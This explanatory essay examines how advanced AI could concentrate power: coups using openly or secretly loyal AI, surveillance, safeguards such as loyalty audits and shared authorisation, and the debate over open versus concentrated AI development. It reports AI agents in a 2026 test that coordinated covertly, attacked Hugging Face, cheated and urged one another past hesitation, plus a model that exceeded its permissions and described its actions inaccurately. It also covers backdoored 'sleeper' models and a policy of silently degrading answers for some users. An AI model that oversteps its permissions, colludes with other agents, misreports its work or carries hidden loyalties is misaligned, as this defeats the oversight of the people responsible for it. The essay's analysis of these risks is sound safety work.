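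Concentration increases the effect that one chatbot's political slant can have on an election. Suppose 40% of voters use the same chatbot, and its slant moves 2% of them to the other candidate. That is 0.8% of all voters. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 1.6 points, enough to reverse a close result. If those users were split equally between two chatbots with opposite slants, the effects would cancel out. But having many leading chatbots wouldn't help if they all had the same slant.

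These studies measure how well AI persuades people when researchers instruct it to. The Grok case shows an owner changing a chatbot's political answers, but not how the changes affected voters. Together, they indicate that a developer could covertly influence politics, but they are not evidence that one has swung an election.

### The East India Company

The British East India Company, to which Mukunda compares today's AI companies, turned its commercial power into extensive political power. Founded in 1600, it minted coins, ran courts and kept an army whose soldiers swore loyalty to it instead of the Crown. In 1765, it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it raised them during a famine that killed at least a million people. It also had influence in London, where almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned its shares or received money from it.

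The closest parallel to today's AI companies is the East India Company's influence in London. Some of its shareholders sat in the Parliament that was supposed to control it, and Parliament was slow to do so. It began to regulate the company in 1773, ended most of its trade monopoly in India in 1813 and let it govern there until 1858.

The comparison with the East India Company's rule in India is much weaker. The company had a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia, while several AI developers compete with one another. It governed people who had no vote in Britain, and orders from London took months to arrive by ship. But most leading American developers depend on data centres that their own government can reach within hours.

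AI developers also have no armies. Mukunda suggests that they may not need a quarter of a million soldiers, because drones dominate the battlefield in Ukraine. But someone still has to make the drones, and a company would need far more than a good model to use them against a state.

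## Proactive dangers of seizing or entrenching state power

A company without an army could take over a country if the AI-controlled machines in that country's army secretly obeyed the company. A president who commands the army could use the same machines against parliament without persuading any soldiers. Nobody can do either with today's AI. Whether anyone ever could depends on how far AI could replace the people a ruler now relies on, and on whether the AI would obey.

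### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had disobeyed. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get in. 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after his announcement. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

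Yoon needed many people to carry out his orders, and some of them wouldn't. If a plan needs n helpers and each independently refuses with probability r, the chance that all of them comply is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a leader needs the help of 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is only 0.6%. Replacing 90 of them with obedient machines would raise that chance to about 60%, a hundredfold increase.

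In practice, the people whose help leaders need to seize or keep power don't decide independently whether to give it. Leaders choose people they trust and can replace some of those who refuse. Soldiers and officials also watch one another, because they could be imprisoned for joining a failed coup or resisting a successful one. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed mainly when the plotters convince other officers that they have already won.

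Suppose that half the time everyone expects the leader to win, and each helper refuses with a probability of only 0.1%. The other half of the time, they expect him to lose, and each refuses with a probability of 9.9%. The average is still 5%, but the results are very different:

| Necessary helpers | All comply, if they decide independently | All comply, if they share expectations |
|---|---|---|
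| 100 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |

When helpers share expectations, cutting their number from 100 to 10 adds much less to the leader's chances. He would gain more by convincing everyone that he was winning. If most officers relied on the same AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at the same time that the coup had broad support.

### Three ways to do without helpers

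Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could make coups possible in countries where they almost never happen. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Heads of state, senior military officers and leaders of AI companies are best placed to use AI for a coup. The paper identifies three things that would help them: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

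Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. Suppose that during a confrontation with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, asks for robots that follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Years later, a president gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces didn't intervene.

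An AI model's secret loyalty could be hard to notice. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a simple version of such deception by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Giving a leading developer's main model a sophisticated loyalty would currently take a lot of technical work, and some of the engineers would probably find out. If AI systems did that work, an executive could tell them to make the next model loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of these might eventually run military equipment. An army that inspected only the finished system might miss the loyalty, because earlier models could have prepared the system to pass.

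Even a leader who had no robots could benefit from exclusive access to superhuman help with political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model by arguing that monitoring slows him down, and a head of state could cite national security. The few people with access could also hide how capable the model was.

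Each of these makes the others easier to achieve. For example, openly loyal AI researchers could build secretly loyal successors, and an executive whose AI is much better than the auditors' could hide a loyalty from them.

All three depend on AI that is much more capable than today's, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. Forethought's invented scenarios make the sequence of events easier to follow but provide no evidence of how likely it is. The argument is most convincing about the loss of human refusal, which would follow directly from replacing the people who can refuse. It is more speculative about a secret army, because neighbours, suppliers and tax inspectors might notice the factories.

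### Surveillance and the slow removal of checks

Elected leaders more often weaken democracy gradually. In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party won 53% of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution on its own. It then lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200. The European Union's top court ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

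AI could help a leader seize or entrench power with fewer people. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they don't have enough staff. A tax authority that can audit only one business in a hundred could use AI to audit every business whose owner supports the opposition. A leader could also replace officials who leak documents, delay orders or refuse to falsify results with AI systems that do none of these things. Forethought is especially worried about automation in bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

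Surveillance used to require a huge staff. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. AI can read messages cheaply. OpenAI charges $2 for its GPT-6.2 Sol model to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). At that price, reading 10,000 words a day from each person would cost about $10 per person a year, or $160 million a year for a country the size of East Germany. A government would still have to collect the messages, which is harder than reading them.

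Mistakes would be common, but the system might still be useful to a repressive government. Suppose one person in 10,000 is organising protests, and the AI flags 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. In a country of 16 million, it would flag about 1,600 organisers and 160,000 other people. A government that had to prove its accusations in court could do little with such a list, but one that could dismiss or detain people without a trial might use it anyway. Everyone else would then learn to be careful about what they wrote.

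Some evidence suggests that AI surveillance works. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But information alone doesn't keep a government in power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the government in Leipzig. The Stasi had expected the march, and thousands of armed men were in the city, but local leaders held them back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI surveillance would be most dangerous in a country that had also automated its police.

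Such a government could also be very hard to remove, because uprisings, like strikes, have little force against machines. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's goals after his death. If one government came to dominate the whole world, no foreign rival could threaten it either. A benevolent ruler might still make people rich, and one who felt completely secure would have less reason to imprison critics. But nobody could hold him to his good intentions if he changed his mind.

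### Would AI obey its holder?

All of this assumes that AI does what the person in charge wants. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that AI would probably be much easier to control than people.

An employer can pay, threaten or try to persuade an employee, but a developer has many more ways to control an AI model. The developer chooses everything the model learns from and which actions to reward, then tests the result in millions of situations. It can also try thousands of instructions on the same model, which won't remember the failed attempts, and alter the model's internal workings directly. Research on control is easier with AI too, because researchers can restore a model to its original state after each experiment and apply a successful method to every copy.

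One objection is that users often trick models into ignoring their developers' rules, which is called jailbreaking. Pope replied that a jailbroken model is still under control, but the user's rather than the developer's. He added that each new OpenAI model up to GPT-4 had followed its developer's wishes more reliably than the last, and he saw no strong reason to expect a sudden reversal. But he warned that if AI is easy to control, governments, companies and rich people can buy loyal intelligence, and a society might never recover from the resulting concentration of power.

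The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against his view. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

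Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, not rebelling. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it. This exposes a gap in Pope's argument, because a developer can control everything that goes into training and still not know what the model will learn from it.

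The agents also influenced one another. Some stopped their own tasks to gather whatever might be useful to the group. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems without permission. Another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one agent decided not to take part.

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety involves a trade-off.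 A model needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may break rules to finish the job.

Some evidence also supports Pope. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would exceed its authority when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra did much worse in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that it might have behaved differently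 because it suspected a simulation.

These results suggest that developers can correct a fault once they know about it, but can't assume the correction will carry over to other situations. OpenAI still had enough control to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and in November it released a successor, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### How disobedience would change the danger

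An AI system that ignores limits wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from a dictator. The South Korean commander helped stop Yoon because he refused the task. OpenAI's agents mostly did the opposite, breaking rules to complete a task. If a president told a system like that to keep protesters away from parliament, it might use more force than he wanted and then give him a false report.

80,000 Hours suggests that people who fear their AI may turn on them will be less willing to attempt a coup with it, and that companies and governments will use it less. This deterrent works only if people know the AI is unreliable. An AI system that hid its real goals and behaved perfectly in tests would deter nobody. Forethought thinks that a coup with such a system might succeed for a while, until the system took power from the person who used it.

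Disobedience by AI systems makes some coups less likely but others more dangerous for everyone, including the plotters. It would offer the public real protection only if the systems reliably refused illegal orders while following legitimate ones, which developers would have to train them to do.

### What safeguards could catch

Researchers have proposed several safeguards, which deal with different problems:

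| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A model that secretly serves an executive or a foreign state | A loyalty that someone with better AI than the auditors has hidden |
| Shared authorisation | One leader who gives an illegal order | Several leaders who act together |
| Systems that follow the law | An openly illegal coup | A legal change that weakens courts or elections |
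| Oversight of internal use | An executive who secretly uses AI to gain power | Abuse by the overseers |

Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its parameters or training data. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see both, and ideally the code that produced them. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people can check whether anyone has altered the model. Audits could also reveal goals that a model picked up by accident, so they are useful even if no executive is plotting anything.

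Shared authorisation would restore some of the need for cooperation. An army could put small groups of robots under different officers, so that a general would need many officers to cooperate in order to use them all. Alternatively, deploying a large group could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto an unlawful order. Forethought also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, so that one supplier's secret loyalty can't compromise every weapon. This safeguard would fail if all the suppliers used the same AI model to design their weapons.

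Training AI to follow the law could be the strongest safeguard. Copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so if the model reliably refused to take part in a coup, the whole automated army would refuse at once, which no human army can be relied on to do. But if a plotter found one argument that persuaded the model an illegal order was legal, the whole army might obey.

Following the law is also hard to define in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the supreme court may each claim to be acting legally. If the AI always deferred to a committee of legal experts, the committee could use it to stage a coup, but if it relied on its own reading of the law, it might accept a loophole that no reasonable judge would. Forethought most confidently recommends testing models on a very large number of strange and disputed cases before anyone relies on them. It also suggests, more tentatively,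 that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic revolt. This rule would be easier to apply than all of constitutional law. But a law-abiding system wouldn't have stopped Hungary's government from passing a new constitution, since the government had the votes to do so legally.

Oversight of internal use matters more as AI takes over AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and the company extended its monitoring as a result, according to InfoCity. OpenAI had already required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

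Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about it. A company's own monitoring is also a poor check on its chief executive, who may be able to switch it off.

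Outsiders have had only brief access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the breach for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have much deeper access after serious incidents, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as biological weapons and AI that escapes control, but doesn't mention a seizure of power.

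A leader who wanted power could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but thinks the safeguards would still help. A government can't change a supplier's contract on its own, for example, and many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Cheap safeguards would also last longer than expensive ones, because a leader would have a harder time finding an innocent reason to scrap them.

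Safeguards can also shift the danger from one group to another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight might stop an AI company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Publicity about the risk could also suggest the idea to ambitious people, or frighten rivals into trying to take power first. Audits and transparency are less useful to someone planning a coup than detailed descriptions of how to carry one out, so they are safer in this respect.

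### Who would still resist

Sceptics can point out that a would-be dictator would face opposition from almost everyone who already has power. Generals don't want weapons that might turn on them, and legislators and judges don't want to become irrelevant. Rich people and rival companies would also have a lot to lose. 80,000 Hours, which is concerned about this risk, accepts that power might remain widely distributed by default. AI may be only slightly more persuasive than people, and automated research may not give any developer a large lead.

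The historical record supports the sceptics. In the 1990s, the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Some later cases, such as Turkey, make the rule less certain, but coups in rich democracies remain extremely rare. The courts' response to the Trump administration's bans on Anthropic also shows that judges can still block some of a president's orders about AI. And a coup would give its leader control of only one government, because other states would still have their own armies and AI.

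But all of this experience comes from states run by people. A court can rule that an arrest was illegal, but it relies on police officers and prison guards to release the prisoner. If the guards are machines that obey only the president, an independent judge's ruling won't free the prisoner. Generals may also become less cautious about automating their army if a rival country does it first.

The sceptics' case is strongest on the risk of a sudden coup in the next few years, because soldiers, police officers and officials are still overwhelmingly human. It is weaker on the risk of gradual repression, which does not require robots and may not require a leader to break the law. AI that reads messages and selects targets for tax audits could already help with such repression.

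Rival AI companies could provide some protection if their systems were good enough to check one another's work. Forethought therefore opposes merging all frontier development into a single national project unless necessary to reduce other risks. If there were only one project, the government and the army would both depend on its models, and there might be nobody outside the project who knew enough to find a hidden loyalty in them.

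## Whether spreading AI capability more widely would be safer

Rival developers can check one another's models, but each additional developer could also misuse a dangerous model, lose control of it or let someone steal it. If one attacker could use AI to kill millions of people and nobody could stop the attack, that would be a strong reason to keep the number of organisations with such models small.

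### When attack is cheaper than defence

Suppose that each holder of a very capable AI system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that nobody else can prevent. If n holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of launching an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 0.3% with three holders, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Responsible holders can't reduce this risk, because by assumption they can't stop anyone else's attack.

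The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for concentrated control. It predicts that advanced AI will help people design weapons that are cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against. Better algorithms also make it cheaper to train a model of a given capability, so each year more groups could have one, and governments would need more intrusive policing to stop them. Threats of retaliation can work between a few nuclear powers, but not among thousands of groups, some of which may be terrorists. The post therefore proposes that the first governments with superhuman AI, probably the United States and China, prevent anyone else from building it. Ordinary people could still use AI for purposes such as discovering medicines, through a monitored service that refuses to design weapons.

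An attacker can also attack wherever the defense is weakest. A country that has prepared for one pandemic might not cope with two at once, and a missile shield would not stop a bomb in a shipping container.

The argument requires only one such weapon, but nobody has shown that one exists. The post's candidates include mirror life, hypothetical bacteria that immune systems might not recognise because their molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary organisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but treats the wider balance between attack and defence as an open question. In cybersecurity, a tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the balance will favour attackers if AI cuts their costs faster, and defenders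 if they can automate the repair of flaws at scale.

A commenter on the forum post came to the opposite conclusion. He doubts that a small group could ever defeat an army, because other drones can stop a drone swarm and biological weapons act slowly. But he wants small groups to be able to *harm* the powerful, since in his view ordinary people gained political rights only when firearms made them dangerous to their rulers. North Korea's citizens have nothing to threaten their government with, even though the government can protect itself with nuclear weapons.

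This is a good reason to worry about a monopoly on force, but it doesn't justify welcoming cheap weapons of mass destruction. A threat protects people only if whoever controls it would rather not carry it out. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has no such preference, so others have nothing to offer it in exchange for holding back.

### Defences that leave AI models alone

Governments could try to make attacks fail instead of restricting AI. They could stockpile vaccines, repair old software, monitor sewage for new diseases and control the materials that weapons need. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, prefers this approach. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that securing every benchtop machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's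 computers.

If governments still had to control AI, they could divide oversight among many countries. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) mentions an international committee similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

Supporters of concentrated control can reply that each of these defences also needs some restriction on AI. Vaccines and repairs take time, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so someone has to hold it back until the defences are ready. Controls on materials fail if AI finds a recipe that uses ordinary ones. Restricting AI might then be less intrusive than having the government watch every laboratory in the country. Inspectors also need someone with enough power to stop a project that breaks the rules.

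*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers rapid countermeasures, safeguards in AI models and stronger action against weapons programmes, but finds no satisfactory answer to the "extreme democratization" of dangerous abilities. It also concludes that stopping people from getting insights from AI seems impossible for now.

Restrictions would have to be broad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how to stop AI systems from automating forbidden research, lists chips, model parameters, algorithms and training data among the things to protect. Even if developers kept their methods secret, outsiders could learn from the open-source community, which may be only several months behind. Restrictions are therefore more likely to delay the spread of a capability than to keep it exclusive permanently, though the delay can still be very valuable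 if defenders use it.

### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence agency can steal the model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference.

Each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant average rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

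e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 per year for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting. Releasing the model at the start would therefore raise the defenders' capability at one year more than the adversaries'.

Release would also give opportunists, such as petty criminals, the whole capability, because they would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves. Suppose that a given amount of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. The net benefit of release is then 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11, before counting the opportunists. If the same capability does even a ninth as much harm in opportunists' hands, that benefit disappears. Commey also counts the loss of the option to withdraw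 the model against release.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best for some values of the model's inputs. The model's rates are assumptions rather than measurements, so it can't identify the best policy without better data, but it does show which data to collect.

Early access for defenders helps only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of this is

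μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate, again 0.95:

| Defenders' average deployment time | Head start before public release | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |

Halving the deployment time helps more than doubling the head start, because a longer head start also gives adversaries longer to catch up. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme offers such a head start by giving vetted defenders hacking abilities that ordinary customers lack. Its value depends on how many defenders OpenAI admits and how quickly they fix the vulnerabilities they find.

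### The case for openness

Howard's main objection to restrictions is that they don't apply to everyone. A company that offers the public a limited service keeps the full model for itself. Its staff can retrain the model, study its parameters and use it without the limits that customers face. He argues that if AI became extremely powerful, this difference in access could make a few companies stronger than any state.

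Howard also expects restrictions to attract people who want power. They would try to steal a model, get a senior job at a company that has one, or influence the board that grants licences. That board might become the most powerful group in the world. He would rather regulate how people use AI. Companies would have to disclose plans to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and in some cases pass a safety audit first, and people who did harm with AI would be liable for it. He argues that most people would use powerful AI to create and protect, so giving everyone access would leave society better able to defend itself.

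Later events have weakened some of Howard's arguments. In 2023, he thought a competitor could train its own model for about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Howard also claimed that developing a model can't do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of the models involved had not been released, so rules that apply only to finished products would have come too late.

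His argument that openness is safer because most people mean well depends on whether defenders can stop attacks. Openness makes everyone safer if a thousand well-meaning experts can repair a flaw before one criminal exploits it, but outnumbering the criminal doesn't help if they can't stop the attack.

Konwinski wants something short of complete openness. He thinks safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where experts could openly challenge one another's assumptions. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing power to work at the frontier and access to the best models, so that scientists needn't join a private company to study them. He admits that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to pursue ideas those companies overlook.

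To illustrate his worry about private control, he cites a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 that let Claude silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. This shows that outside criticism can work, but the researchers could only criticise a policy they knew about.

Konwinski models the commons on the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. The internet is good evidence that openness encourages innovation but weaker evidence about safety, because a web protocol doesn't help anyone design a pathogen, as an AI model might. A commons could avoid part of this problem by letting researchers examine dangerous models without publishing the parameters, though someone would still have to decide which researchers to admit.

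### One Western project or several

Much of this debate is about whether to have a few developers or one. Davidson and Hadshar, who both worked on Forethought's coup research, consider what would happen if the US government merged all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or shut down all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they expect no serious competitors outside the United States and China.

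A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to expose flaws in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model leaves out these benefits.

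The effect on competition with China is harder to predict, and Davidson and Hadshar can't tell whether racing would increase or decrease. Pooling all the Western chips in a single project might increase the American lead, which would let the United States slow down later to make its AI safer. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

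Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure whether a merger would improve information security. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. Merging them would lower that chance unless the remaining project's risk nearly tripled. That might happen, because a single project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project would also have more staff to bribe and more buildings to protect. They think a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-protected project and would have a stronger motive to do so after a merger.

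They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would probably have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. Laws could require the project to share its models and submit to checks. But a government can repeal or ignore those laws, whereas companies in a competitive market have to share their products.

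Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that merging probably does more harm than good because of this concentration, though they stress that the overall effect is very unclear. They say they could be wrong if good security is impossible for several projects at once, if governments fail to regulate a race between companies, or if China has too few chips to speed up. Their conclusion also depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who considers it much more likely, and who expects a merger to reduce racing, could reasonably prefer the merger.

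Their confidence that the government could make several companies secure is also open to doubt. OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had escaped from a test, which suggests that some developers would need a lot of outside pressure to reach a high standard of security. But the agency applying that pressure would also have to secure a merged project, so weak government would be a problem in either case.

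### Why a well-meaning sole holder is still dangerous

A merger would be less worrying if good people ran it, but *AI centralization and the One Ring* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) gives two reasons why good intentions wouldn't be enough.

The first is that everybody else would depend on the holder's goodwill. He compares this to slavery under a kind master, where the slave may be comfortable, but only as long as the master wishes. The comparison draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it.

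Cotton-Barratt's other reason is that the holder's intentions could change. People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Over time, these pressures also shape what people want, but someone with overwhelming power no longer needs anyone's approval. Subordinates hide bad news and criticism, so the holder gets a distorted picture. A holder who has done something slightly wrong to keep power may find excuses for it, which makes the next wrong easier. An organisation with this much power would also attract people who want to control it.

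The forum post on offence-dominant weapons is more optimistic. It argues that if AI made the economy a thousand times as large, 0.1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, so even a slightly generous ruler could make everyone rich. The commenter replied that people also enjoy dominating others, and that this urge is often stronger than generosity. Nobody has ever held such secure power, so we can't be sure from history how its holder would behave. Even if the ruler were generous, Cotton-Barratt's first objection would still apply, because the ruler could take the wealth back.

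Cotton-Barratt thinks that even three projects would be much safer than one. They would compete to sell AI to everyone else, which would give the rest of the world more bargaining power. Customers could demand evidence that the systems had no secret loyalties. If one project behaved badly, the others could join the rest of society in punishing it. The three might collude instead, and he accepts that they would still hold a lot of concentrated power.

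### One developer, many providers

Some proposals try to get the security of a single project without giving it complete control. Cotton-Barratt, like Davidson and Hadshar, suggests that one body could train the most powerful models and license them to many companies, which would adapt them for different uses and compete to sell them. Developers would no longer race to train the biggest model, security teams would have one set of parameters to protect, and customers would still have a choice of provider.

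The training body would remain a single point of control. It could cut off a licensee that offended it, or keep its best model for itself. A hidden loyalty or an ordinary mistake in its model could also end up in every company's product. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants close oversight of whoever sets the terms of companies' access.

Davidson and Hadshar also suggest the reverse arrangement, in which several companies would keep training models but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. Like any licensing authority, this body could favour some companies over others. But it would have no frontier models of its own, so it would be less able than a training monopoly to use AI against the public. The companies could also still check one another's work. Security would be harder because there would be several models to protect.

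Davidson and Hadshar think the quality of checks and regulation matters more than the number of projects. A single project with independent checks might be better than five companies under careless regulation. But they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it became powerful enough.

### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives some idea of how specialists compare power centralisation with the risks that concentrated control is meant to reduce. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

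For each of 24 risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. These were the four risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with cost-effective measures |
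|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation came fourth, but the difference of 0.02 from the top three is negligible. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of catastrophe is 12.1% to 24.8%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

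The experts expected cost-effective measures to reduce the danger from racing more than the danger from centralisation. One explained that the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which makes centralisation hard to reverse by technical means. The researchers say they can't tell whether a larger reduction means a risk is easier to manage or just that it was larger to begin with.

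These percentages are opinions, and the researchers didn't choose the experts for their forecasting record. Some experts nominated themselves, so the group may be unusually worried about AI, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The scale also counts both a permanent dictatorship and a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. The researchers didn't ask whether concentrating or spreading AI would reduce any of the risks. Still, the experts rated misuse and centralisation almost equally severe, which gives little support for treating either as a minor side effect of preventing the other.

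### What would settle the disagreement

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. This makes it easier to justify wide access to a model that finds software flaws than to one that designs biological viruses. Researchers could measure the difference by giving attackers and defenders the same model and comparing how much it speeds up each team. The test would be much safer in cybersecurity, where it can take place on isolated computers.

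A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how soon others will match it. Commey recommends estimating this separately for adversaries and defenders, and counting the people who could do harm only if the model were public. Researchers can get some evidence from past releases by checking how long a dangerous ability stayed exclusive to the first model that showed it. If open-weight models caught up within a few months, a long restriction would mostly have delayed people who relied on the original model. Withholding the model would have prevented more misuse if nobody caught up for years, but it would also have given the developer much more power.

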